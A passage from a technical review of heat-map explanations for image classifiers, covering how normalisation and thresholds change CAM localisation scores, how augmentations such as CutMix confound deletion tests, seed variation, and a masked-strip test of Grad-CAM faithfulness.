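| Min-max | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0 |
| Max | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, −1 |
| PaS, p = 90 | 1.18, 0.59, 0.29, 0 | 1.08, 0.81, 0.68, 0 |
| IVR, p = 50 | 1, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 | 1, 0.2, −0.2, −2.2 |

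Only one cell changed, but the second and third cells both brighten under min-max and PaS. At τ = 0.6, the min-max mask grows from one cell to three. Max normalisation and IVR leave the first three cells unchanged.

All of the formulas preserve the order of the cells within an image, so they differ only in where they cut the original map. With τ at 0.5, min-max cuts the second map at 0 and max normalisation cuts it at 2. The formulas give different scores because the same τ is used for thousands of images. If each image could have its own τ, they would lead to much the same boxes. The pointing game and the deletion test use only the order of the cells, so they give the same result under any of these formulas, unless the values are clipped or lose their signs first. An average of rescaled values at keypoints can change with the formula.

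### Six training methods under one protocol

CAM tends to highlight the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head, so the box is too small. Several groups changed the training to spread the map out. Hide-and-Seek (HaS), which Singh and Lee introduced in 2017, divides each training image into a grid and hides squares at random. Because the head is hidden in some images, the network must also learn to recognise the bird by its other parts. ACoL and ADL erase high-scoring regions inside the network during training, SPG trains the network on foreground masks made from its own activations, and CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another.

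The papers reported large gains. On CUB, the share of images with both the right class and a correct box rose from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3%. But Choe and colleagues found that these methods processed their maps differently. CAM used max normalisation with τ at 0.2. The CutMix paper describes max normalisation with τ at 0.15, but its code uses min-max normalisation. Choe and colleagues could not determine the thresholds for ACoL and SPG from the code.

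Choe and colleagues therefore retrained all six methods on three architectures and three datasets (CUB, ImageNet and OpenImages). For each combination, they tried 30 random settings and chose between them using a small set of annotated images separate from the test set. They applied min-max normalisation throughout and gave each method its best τ. Averaged across architectures and datasets, CAM scored 63.8%, and HaS, the best of the newer methods, scored 0.2 points higher. Under MaxBoxAccV2, all five newer methods scored below CAM on average.

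This protocol removes the advantage of a lucky threshold, but it gives every method a generous score, because finding the best τ requires the true boxes of the test images. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) object in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that someone with only class labels could not choose τ this way, and suggest using automatically generated boxes instead.

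A baseline that draws a blob in the centre of every image, regardless of its content, scored 59.7% on CUB, compared with 68.8% for CAM. Much of CAM's score on CUB therefore comes from photographers putting the bird in the middle. A network trained directly on about five annotated images per species scored 92.0%, so about 1,000 boxes were more useful for training a network to locate birds than 6,000 labelled photographs.

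Localising a bird also had little to do with recognising its species. Choe and colleagues chose the stage of training at which each network localised best, which was often early, though they later recommended using the final stage. At the chosen stage, VGG-16 with plain CAM drew correct boxes around 71.1% of the CUB birds but identified the species of only 26.8%. A good box score is therefore no evidence that a network has learned the features that distinguish species.

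Choe and colleagues also explain why a perfect map of the evidence can fail at this task. In photographs of ducks, water may be a better clue to the class than the duck's feet. A map that scores each patch by how strongly it predicts "duck" will then rank the water above the feet, and any threshold low enough to keep the feet will also keep the water. A faithful map of a network that relies on the water therefore gets a lower localisation score.

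### The same networks, rescaled

Kim and colleagues kept Choe and colleagues' training settings and changed only the normalisation. The table gives MaxBoxAccV2 on CUB, averaged over VGG-16, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50.

| Method | Min-max | Max | PaS | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 61.13 | 62.37 | 60.23 | 64.29 |
| HaS | 60.58 | 65.37 | 58.09 | 67.85 |
| CutMix | 60.83 | 64.14 | 59.90 | 66.80 |

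Under min-max, the three methods are within 0.6 points of each other, with CAM ahead. Under IVR, HaS and CutMix lead CAM by 3.6 and 2.5 points. Normalisation happens after training, so the networks are the same in both columns. A researcher would conclude that hiding squares helps a network find birds a good deal if they used IVR, but that it doesn't help if they used min-max.

IVR has an advantage in this comparison because its percentile, p, is tuned on annotated validation images. IVR with p set to 0 is the same as min-max, so a tuned IVR should rarely do worse. But Kim and colleagues tuned p on plain CAM and reused it for the other methods, which if anything favours CAM. Max normalisation has nothing to tune and also puts HaS 3 points ahead, so tuning alone does not explain the reversal.

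The results differ widely between architectures, which the averages don't show. Under IVR, HaS beats CAM by 6.5 points on VGG-16 and 4.4 on ResNet-50, but loses by 0.2 on InceptionV3. CutMix's lead comes almost entirely from VGG-16, where it is 6.3 points ahead, compared with 1.0 and 0.3 on the other two. Kim and colleagues give one score per combination and no spread over repeated training runs, so the smaller of these gaps may be due to chance.

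The low cells explain most of this result. Some CUB maps contain what Kim and colleagues call sinkholes, small regions with values far below zero. Min-max normalisation raises all the other values in such a map, as in the worked example, and the box grows to cover the whole photograph. Kim and colleagues plotted the lowest and highest value of every test map for a VGG-16 trained with HaS. Under min-max, nearly all the maps whose lowest value was below −0.07 gave a wrong box. Under max normalisation, many more of the boxes were right.

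A second experiment traces the sinkholes to the classifier. A CAM goes below zero where channels with negative weights are active. Bae, Noh and Kim had suggested negative weight clamping, which sets those weights to zero before computing the map. When Kim and colleagues added it on CUB, the min-max scores rose to 66.85 for CAM, 70.51 for HaS and 71.02 for CutMix. CutMix gained 10 points, more than it had gained from IVR alone. HaS and CutMix now clearly beat CAM under min-max normalisation, which had shown no difference before clamping.

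Clamping produces better boxes by discarding the evidence against the class, much as Grad-CAM's final ReLU does, so the mean of the clamped map no longer equals the logit. This does not matter for locating birds, but the discarded evidence may be important for explaining why the network chose one species of tern over another.

### Why the best formula depends on the dataset

On ImageNet, the choice of normalisation formula hardly affects the comparison. HaS and CutMix stay within 0.4 points of CAM under all four formulas, although IVR raises the scores of all three methods by 1.5 to 1.9 points over min-max. On OpenImages, CAM beats CutMix by 0.05 to 0.6 points and HaS by about 2 points under all four. Max normalisation gives the best scores on OpenImages, followed by IVR.

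Kim and colleagues attribute this to how much the extremes of the maps vary between images. For VGG-16, they divided the standard deviation of the maps' highest values by that of their lowest. The ratio was about 11 on CUB, 12 on ImageNet and 18 on OpenImages. When the lowest values vary a lot, subtracting them shifts each image by a different amount, so no single τ suits them all. IVR corrects for this, and has less to correct when the lowest values vary little. IVR's best percentile was between 45 and 60 on CUB and between 25 and 35 on ImageNet, while on OpenImages raising it above 0 only lowered the validation score.

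The ratio orders the datasets correctly but can't be the full explanation, because CUB and ImageNet have nearly the same ratio for VGG-16 but best percentiles of 45 and 25. Object size probably matters too. IVR with p at 60 pushes 60% of the cells to zero or below, which suits a photograph where the bird fills a third of the frame but would cut off parts of a bird that fills most of it. OpenImages also has a different score, PxAP, which compares pixels with outlines without using boxes.

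Clamping also changes which formula is best. With clamping, PaS gives the highest ImageNet scores for CAM, HaS and CutMix, but on CUB it is the worst formula for all three, with or without clamping. On OpenImages, clamping moves min-max from third place to first for these methods. No single normalisation is correct, so a claim that one training method localises better than another holds only for a particular formula, dataset and map.

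There is some evidence that the spreading methods do change networks trained on CUB. Every image in CUB shows a bird, so features that all birds share don't help the classifier, and a plain CAM need not cover them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the newer methods make the network respond to these less distinctive features too. This would explain why scores improve on CUB but hardly at all on ImageNet. It would also mean that the higher score reflects a map that covers more of the bird, while the features that separate two species may be in the small part that CAM already covered.

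### Putting several networks on one scale

All these formulas rescale each image separately, so none of them can show that a network responds more strongly to one photograph than to another. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, which studies networks that detect disease in barley grains. They instead divide all the maps from one method by the 99th percentile over the whole set. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, use example images to fix both ends of the scale. To show where a network recognises stripes, they set the top from pictures with stripes and the bottom from pictures without them. A photograph with no stripes can then stay dark, whereas min-max scaling would give its highest cell a 1.

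The same idea could help when comparing training methods. If two networks shared one scale, a nearly flat map would look flat, and a network that responded weakly to birds would look weak. But some differences in strength between networks are meaningless. CAM avoids one problem with raw activations, because it stays the same if a layer's values double and the classifier's weights halve. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) describes a problem that CAM doesn't avoid. Adding the same number to one channel's weight for every class changes all the logits by the same amount, so the softmax gives the same probabilities, but the CAM changes wherever that channel is active.

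The four-cell network from the first section had a CAM of 4, −1, 1, −1 for the seabird, with leaves in the two negative cells. If we add 1 to the second channel's weight for every class, the CAM becomes 4, 1, 1, 1. The leaves now seem to support the seabird, although the network's predictions are unchanged for every image. Rescaling the finished map cannot undo this, because the pattern has changed. One remedy is to subtract each channel's average weight over all classes before computing the map, which cancels the added number. The map then shows what raises the seabird's score above the average score across classes.

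Oh and Noh's remedy is to train a second classifier on the same features, with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, and to draw the maps from that. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised CAM's MaxBoxAccV2 from 63.53 to 64.73. But the improved map describes the second classifier, while the original still makes the predictions.

A network with larger logits will have brighter maps on a shared scale. It may be more confident but use the same parts of the image as the other network. Dividing each network's maps by a single number for that network, such as the 99th percentile over the test set, removes this overall difference in brightness but keeps the differences between images. The scaled maps can no longer show whether one network responds more strongly than the other, so a researcher would have to check that in the class scores.

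### Normalisation and localisation since 2025

Min-max scaling is still widely used, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. The review names one alternative, dividing by a kind of average magnitude, which is less sensitive to outliers. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) still describes a simple threshold as the way to locate an object from a map. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) compares the maps of networks trained with different objectives using MaxBoxAccV2, which at least scores each network at its best threshold.

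Some recent pipelines lose information about sign as well as strength. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes the absolute value of every map before min-max scaling, so that the scores reflect where relevance lies and not how large the numbers are. This turns the map 4, 2, 1, −4 into 1, 0.33, 0, 1, so the strongest evidence against the class ties with the strongest evidence for it. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares network maps with records of where people looked. It sets negative values to zero because human gaze has no counterpart to evidence against a class, and warns that this conversion "is not a formality".

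The problem that Kim and colleagues found also occurs outside localisation. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) tests whether attributions from four versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, predict which object a listener will look at. With negative attributions set to zero, all four networks showed the expected effect before the object was named. With a softmax, two did, and with the original values, none did. The choice of normalisation mattered less for the two larger networks.

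Localisation research has moved away from explaining classifiers. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) leaves DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, unchanged and adds one small module that separates object from background and another that predicts the class. On CUB, 98.5% of its boxes are correct, against 55.1% for a VGG-16 with CAM. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since Choe and colleagues got 71.1% from CAM on VGG-16 with the best threshold and the same IoU limit of 0.5. Most of it comes from better localisation of the birds. But the module that produces the map plays no part in classifying the species, so the map can't show which features the classifier uses.

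*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compares CAM, Grad-CAM and a new method, PACE, on both their maps' overlap with annotated boxes and their faithfulness. PACE multiplies the CAM by a second map of how unusual each patch looks compared with 1,000 other X-rays. As with the birds, the cut-off can change which method ranks higher. On one dataset, PACE trailed CAM by 5.6 percentage points when both maps were cut at half their range. When Qiu adjusted the cut-offs to give boxes of similar size, PACE led by 1.3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

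Qiu then correlated each map with the results of occlusion, the masking test that Selvaraju and colleagues had used on Grad-CAM. The overlap column gives the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1, a lenient threshold. Both columns use the same DenseNet-121 classifier and 984 annotated boxes.

| Map | Overlap with annotated boxes | Rank correlation with masking |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 52.7% | 0.223 |
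| Grad-CAM | 56.9% | 0.205 |
| PACE | 63.6% | 0.154 |

The maps rank in opposite orders in the two columns. PACE's last place for faithfulness is expected, because half of its information comes from a network that the classifier doesn't use. It also came last on the two other classifiers that Qiu tested. PACE's lead over CAM in overlap shrinks from 10.8 to 5.0 points when the boxes are of similar size. PACE is still more useful to a doctor who wants to find the abnormal region, but CAM shows more accurately what the classifier responded to.

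## CutMix and related methods: comparing networks that differ in robustness

Qiu's masking test compared three maps of the same classifiers. Masking is harder to interpret when the networks differ, especially if one was trained on images with pieces missing or replaced. CutMix and related methods train networks this way, and researchers have often used heat maps to explain why these methods work.

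### What the methods do to an image

Cutout blacks out a random square of each training image and keeps the label. Mixup blends two whole photographs, as in a double exposure, and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix, which Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) introduced in *CutMix*, cuts a rectangle out of one photograph and fills it with the same rectangle from another:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

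ỹ = λ y_A + (1 − λ) y_B

Here x_A and x_B are the two images, y_A and y_B are their labels, and M is a grid with 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere. ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The share λ of the first image that stays visible is a random number between 0 and 1. If a piece of a poodle photograph covers 40% of a Saint Bernard photograph, the label becomes 0.6 Saint Bernard and 0.4 poodle. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.3% with ordinary training, 77.1% with Cutout, 77.4% with Mixup and 78.6% with CutMix.

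To check that CutMix "is indeed learning to recognize two objects" from partial views, Yun and colleagues combined one photograph of a Saint Bernard with one of a miniature poodle in each of the three ways, then drew a CAM for each breed. According to the paper, the CutMix maps locate both dogs accurately, while the Mixup maps show that the network has trouble selecting cues.

However, all of these maps come from one ordinary ResNet-50 that had never been trained with CutMix. Yun and colleagues chose it to isolate the effect of the altered images. The figure therefore compares three kinds of image in one network, not three ways of training. An ordinary network can find both dogs in this collage, which makes it plausible that collages are useful training material, but the figure can't show what a network learns from them.

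Maps from a CutMix-trained network would have been more relevant, but one pair of dogs could only show that such a network sometimes separates two objects, not how often. Collages resemble the CutMix network's training images but not the ordinary network's, so any advantage might disappear on normal photographs. The localisation scores use normal photographs, but CutMix's lead in those scores depended on the normalisation.

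### Adding up the heat

In *FMix*, Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020) trained five networks per recipe on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They added up the values in each test image's Grad-CAM map and averaged the totals, rather than hand-picking images. The averages were 146 for ordinary training, 162 for Mixup and 131 for CutMix, with standard deviations between networks of 5, 3 and 6. They had expected a higher total for Mixup. They reasoned that it stops a network from learning details specific to single images, so more of the early features contribute to the output.

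The differences are larger than the training noise. A single CutMix network and a single ordinary one would differ by 15 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, so comparing only one pair could be misleading. Averaging five networks of each kind reduces that standard deviation to about 3.5.

It is less clear what the total measures. Where they report the scores, Harris and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the maps. If they used min-max normalisation, a higher total means that the heat covers more of the image. If they used raw values, it may only mean that the network's logits are larger. The total doesn't show where the heat lies in either case. Mixup and CutMix both raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 94.6% to 95.7% and 96.0% respectively, but moved the total in opposite directions, so neither a higher nor a lower total is a sign of better features.

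### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into small squares and rank them by the map's values.
2. Cover the highest-ranked square with a constant colour, run the network and record the probability of the class.
3. Cover the next square as well, and continue until nothing is visible.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the image covered, and compute the area under the curve.

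A small area means that the probability fell early, so the map gave high ranks to squares that the prediction depended on. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked squares first, so a large area is better. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) defines both scores this way. Some researchers instead cover the lowest-ranked squares first. The probability should then stay high for longer, so a large area is better.

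An area means little without a comparison to covering squares in random order. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a network that identifies diseases from photographs of leaves. Its deletion areas were 0.356 and 0.340 for two CAM methods and 0.225 for random order, so covering the pixels ranked most important first did less damage than covering pixels at random. The paper explains that the leaf fills most of the frame, so removing one compact region leaves most of the texture that helps identify the disease. The deletion and insertion tests can also disagree. In *EvalAttAI* (2023), the attribution methods that did best on deletion could do worst on insertion, and vice versa.

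Masking results are also hard to compare between networks, because a network trained on partly covered images loses confidence more slowly under masking, however good its map is. Suppose an image has four regions holding 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of evidence for its class, and a map correctly ranks them in that order for two networks. The first is an ordinary network, whose probability for the class is the number of visible units divided by 10. The second, trained with something like Cutout, needs only half the evidence, so its probability is the number of visible units divided by 5, up to a maximum of 1.

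| Regions covered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, most important first | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary, least important first | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Ordinary, random order | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Robust, most important first | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.575 |
| Robust, least important first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.825 |
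| Robust, random order | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.725 |

The map looks more faithful to the ordinary network if we cover the most important regions first, where a smaller area under the curve is better, but more faithful to the robust network if we cover the least important regions first, where a larger area is better. Both results come from how well each network tolerates missing regions.

One could try to remove this effect by measuring each curve's distance from the curve for random order. With the least important first, the distance is 0.125 for the ordinary network and 0.1 for the robust one. With the most important first, the distances are 0.125 and 0.15 respectively. The differences are smaller than before, but which network scores better still depends on the order of covering.

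The effect is large in real networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images. On test images with the most damaging patch removed, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, while accuracy on intact images rose by less than a point. They conclude that step-by-step deletion is unsuitable for comparing networks, because masked images are unlike those some networks were trained on and the score changes with a network's general level of confidence.

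Hesse and colleagues' alternative covers one patch at a time and records the drop in the logit. The score is the rank correlation between these drops and the map's totals for the same patches, much like the occlusion test in the Grad-CAM paper. Since only the order of the patches within an image counts, a network can't score better just by being more or less confident. They first fine-tune every network on images with missing patches, so that the test images resemble ones it has been trained on. This complicates a study of CutMix or Cutout, because it gives every network some of the training whose effect the study is meant to measure. Covering single patches can also miss redundant evidence, for example when the network could recognise a bird by either its head or its tail.

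Another remedy is to rescale each network's score by the lowest and highest values that network could reach. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) does this for networks that process text. Rescaling changed the ranking of networks considerably but preserved the ranking of attribution methods within each network. Masking scores are therefore much safer for comparing maps of one network than for comparing networks.

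### Mixed images and interpretability: Won, Bae and Kim

Won, Bae and Kim (2023) recognised this problem in *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* and proposed subtracting the random-order curve. In June 2025 they revised the study as *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks*, with more augmentations and attribution methods. In both versions they conclude that mixing images in training makes networks less interpretable.

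The revision compares ordinary training to Mixup, CutMix and three newer methods. SaliencyMix is CutMix with patches chosen for their visual prominence. RecursiveMix pastes in images that are already mixtures, and PixMix blends photographs with fractals and other patterns without changing the label. Won and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and used published ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. They drew maps with four gradient-based methods (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) and with IBA, which adds noise to the network's internal features to find which ones the network needs.

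Two scores measure alignment with human annotations, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks classified confidently and correctly. EnergyPG is the share of a map's total heat that falls inside the annotated box:

EnergyPG = (heat inside the box) / (heat in the whole map)

EHR cuts the map at a series of thresholds, divides the heat inside the box by the number of pixels above the threshold at each one, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Both scores reflect how the heat is distributed within the highlighted region, unlike the boxes in localisation research.

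The faithfulness score is Inter-Model Deletion. Won and colleagues cover squares of 7 by 7 pixels on ImageNet, or 2 by 2 on CIFAR-10, starting with the least important. They repeat this in five random orders and subtract:

Inter-Model Deletion = (area, least important first) − (area, random order)

The table gives averages over the five attribution methods. The first five columns of numbers are for ImageNet. Higher is better for all scores except random order, which measures robustness.

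| Training | EnergyPG | EHR | Least important first | Random order | Inter-Model Deletion | Same, on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.559 | 0.326 | 68.14 | 16.00 | 52.13 | 27.53 |
| Mixup | 0.489 | 0.308 | 68.45 | 18.69 | 49.76 | 12.15 |
| CutMix | 0.500 | 0.301 | 65.39 | 19.23 | 46.16 | 15.69 |
| SaliencyMix | 0.476 | 0.285 | 66.30 | 20.49 | 45.82 | 17.96 |
| RecursiveMix | 0.530 | 0.315 | 73.79 | 21.16 | 52.63 | 19.48 |
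| PixMix | 0.524 | 0.318 | 76.08 | 27.22 | 48.85 | 24.26 |

(The paper prints 63.14 instead of 68.14 for ordinary training, but the five values behind the average give 68.14, and so does the subtraction.)

All five augmentations lowered both alignment scores on average. All five also lowered Inter-Model Deletion on CIFAR-10, and all but RecursiveMix lowered it on ImageNet, where RecursiveMix scored slightly higher but the difference was not statistically significant. Won and colleagues found a similar decline in vision transformers fine-tuned with TokenMixup, a variant that mixes patches inside the network. The average fell from 34.3 to between 31.2 and 33.5.

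The alignment result depends heavily on one attribution method, guided backpropagation, which accounts for about 70% of the EnergyPG gap between ordinary training and Mixup and more than half of the gap between ordinary training and CutMix. With Grad-CAM, RecursiveMix scored higher than ordinary training, at 0.569 against 0.549. As with the ducks on water, a low score may also mean that the network really uses more of the background.

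### Does the subtraction remove the confound?

Won and colleagues support their correction with correlations across the six networks. On ImageNet, the correlation between the uncorrected score and the random-order score was 0.869 (about 0.75 with the misprint corrected), which suggests that the uncorrected score partly measured robustness. After the subtraction, the correlation was −0.192. With only six networks, a correlation near zero is weak evidence that robustness no longer affects the score. The four-region example also shows that subtraction can leave a bias even when the map is equally good for both networks.

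PixMix has the highest uncorrected score on both datasets but falls below ordinary training on both after the random-order score is subtracted. However, a robust network has less room to improve on random order. If the largest possible area is 100, PixMix could gain at most 72.8 points over random order on ImageNet, and ordinary training could gain 84. PixMix achieves 67% of its possible gain and ordinary training 62%. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 40% and 39%. Dividing by the possible gain is no more correct than subtracting, but it ranks PixMix above ordinary training on both datasets.

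The first version of the study also included Cutout, whose maps scored higher on Inter-Model Deletion than the ordinary network's (71.4 against 67.4 with Grad-CAM). Won and colleagues called this natural, because the Cutout network had trained on images resembling those in the deletion test. If so, familiarity with covered images still raises a network's corrected score. The revision omits Cutout. It also omits a count of concept detectors, in which SaliencyMix had the fewest, but such counts have the problems described for DELTA.

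The evidence against CutMix and SaliencyMix is stronger. On both datasets, networks trained with them score lower than ordinarily trained networks before the subtraction, after it, and as a share of the possible gain. Greater robustness should raise the uncorrected score, so it can't explain why theirs is lower.

Lower confidence might explain this, however. Won and colleagues trained networks with only one part of Mixup, mixing either the images or the labels. On ImageNet, the score fell from 52.1 to 51.1 with mixed images and to 45.7 with mixed labels. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 27.5 to 19.0 and 13.4. They then tried label smoothing, which leaves the images alone and spreads part of each label evenly over all classes. The score fell as they smoothed more. With half of each label spread out, it was 39.5 on ImageNet and 11.6 on CIFAR-10.

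They infer that mixed labels weaken the connection between a network and its maps. But mixed and smoothed labels also teach a network to give lower probabilities. Halving every probability halves both deletion curves and the distance between them, even if the network uses the same parts of the image. With half the label spread over ten classes, the network learns to give the right class a probability of 0.55. Multiplying the original CIFAR-10 score by 0.55 gives 15.1, which accounts for most of the drop to 11.6. This assumes that the curves show unscaled probabilities, as the formula in the revision suggests. Dividing each curve by the probability for the intact image would be a simple check.

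A network can also learn to score higher on the test. Won and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 networks for ten more rounds with Inter-Model Deletion as an added training goal. The score rose from 12.2 to 18.3 for Mixup and from 15.7 to 19.1 for CutMix. They see this as a way to make networks easier to explain. But part of the gain could come from the networks becoming less confident when random squares are missing, which would raise the score without making the maps more accurate.

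### How much maps vary between seeds

The standard errors and significance tests in the Won study measure variation between images. Won and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the tests show that these particular networks differ, but not whether another pair trained with the same recipes would. A difference can be attributed to the recipes only if it is larger than the difference between networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds.

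In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, with ten training runs for each of six architectures. Among the architectures that tracked authenticity and not just image quality, Grad-CAM maps were mostly stable between runs. But each run trained only the last few layers and left the pretrained layers that supply the feature maps frozen. Retraining a whole network, as a comparison of CutMix with ordinary training requires, could produce much more variation between seeds. Maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the architectures predicted people's ratings about equally well.

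Averages over many images seem to be steadier than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) acknowledges that maps vary between seeds, but reports that correlations computed from the heat in each image region remained stable for ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. *CASE* (2025) ranked attribution methods by how much their maps differed between classes, and got the same ranking across five seeds of DenseNet-201. This supports comparisons of attribution methods, but doesn't show that a ranking of training recipes would be equally stable.

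The worst result comes from a very small dataset without images. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select the molecular measurements that indicate heat stress in corals. When only the seed changed, the selected measurements overlapped no more than random choices would, with a stability index between 0 and 0.06. A simple statistical test selected the same measurements every time. Networks trained on a million photographs are probably far more stable, but the result shows how much an attribution can depend on the random starting weights.

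Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar robustness either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to an input leave a network's answer unchanged. The standard deviation over ten seeds was 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy in an earlier study of ResNet-50. A network's tolerance of covered squares is a different property and may vary less. If it varies between seeds, deletion scores will vary with it.

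The FMix totals varied by 2% to 5% between seeds, which gives a rough estimate of seed variation for Grad-CAM. If EnergyPG varied by 3%, two ordinary ResNet-50 networks would often differ by about 0.02. With Grad-CAM, Mixup scored 0.019 below ordinary training and CutMix 0.028 below, so either gap could be due to the seed. Mixup's gap of 0.25 with guided backpropagation is far too large to be due to the seed.

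## Networks with a blind strip or random weights

When a network trained with CutMix produces an odd heat map, the map may be wrong, or the network may use odd features. To tell which, researchers need a network for which they already know part of the answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built one that cannot use the bottom of the image, so any heat there is a mistake in the map. Another approach is to replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether its maps change.

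### A strip that cannot affect the output

Taimeskhanov and colleagues started from VGG-16, in which five blocks of convolutional layers feed three dense layers. They removed the last pooling layer, which leaves a grid of 14 by 14 cells. A dense layer has a separate weight for every cell of every channel, whereas global average pooling treats all the cells of a channel alike. In the first dense layer, the team set the weights for the bottom nine rows of the grid to zero and kept them at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows reach the classifier.

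The blind part of the photograph is much smaller than the blind part of the grid, because cells in the fifth row also respond to pixels well below their own position. The researchers traced the connections back to the image and found that only the bottom 54 of its 224 rows of pixels, or 24%, can't affect the output.

The masked network still classifies images reasonably well. Its first choice was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network trained without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the difference is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

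They then made two test sets, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class, so that the strip shows part of a second animal. The join is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the pictures so that one animal was mostly inside the strip. A map that highlights the lower animal looks right to a person, although the network can't see that animal.

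The score is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values) of the map inside the strip, divided by the L2 norm of the whole map. Apart from HiResCAM, the methods in the table differ mainly in how they weight each channel.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
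| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

A map with the same value everywhere would score √(54/224), or about 49%, so Grad-CAM does considerably better than a map that ignores the network. Squaring Grad-CAM's score shows that the strip holds about 5% of the map's total squared values, compared with 24% for the uniform map. But the correct share is zero, and Grad-CAM's scores on STACK-MIX have a standard deviation of 13.4 points across images, so some maps must be much worse than the average.

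EigenCAM scores slightly higher than the uniform map. EigenCAM is an activation map, like those in the DELTA study, so zeros in the dense layer can't affect it directly.

### One weight for a whole channel

Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradient over the grid and multiplies the whole channel by that average. In the masked network, the gradient is zero in the bottom nine rows, but the average also includes the top five rows and is usually not zero, so Grad-CAM gives the bottom rows weight too. If a channel responds to fur, and fur at the top of the image raises the class score, the map will also highlight fur at the bottom.

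A single channel with four cells is enough to show this. The dense layer ignores the bottom row:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel value | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight in the dense layer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The logit is 2 + 1 = 3. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM halves every value. Its highest value is in the bottom-left cell, which has no effect on the logit.

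Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also highlight the strip, even though they use real changes in the output instead of gradients. Ablation-CAM switches off each channel in turn and measures how far the class score falls. Score-CAM uses each channel to mask the image and measures the resulting class score. This happens because both methods still give each channel a single weight.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a smaller network, with one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and one linear layer that ignores the bottom half of the grid. All the other weights are random. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value at any position has a positive lower bound that grows with the brightness of the pixels there. On average, the map therefore highlights all parts of the image that aren't black, including those in the half the network ignores.

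The theorem is weaker than it may sound. Before Grad-CAM's final ReLU, the weighted sum at each position is as likely to be negative as positive, so the ReLU alone makes the average positive. The theorem also applies only to untrained networks, so the experiment with the trained VGG network is better evidence of how Grad-CAM behaves in practice.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified the averaging as a problem. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

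H(i,j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j)

If only one dense layer follows the last convolutional layer, these values add up to the logit, apart from a constant term, and HiResCAM gives the exact contribution of each cell. The masked VGG has three dense layers, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. HiResCAM scores 0% on that network because the gradient is zero in the masked rows, and the test can't show whether its map is right in the rows the network uses.

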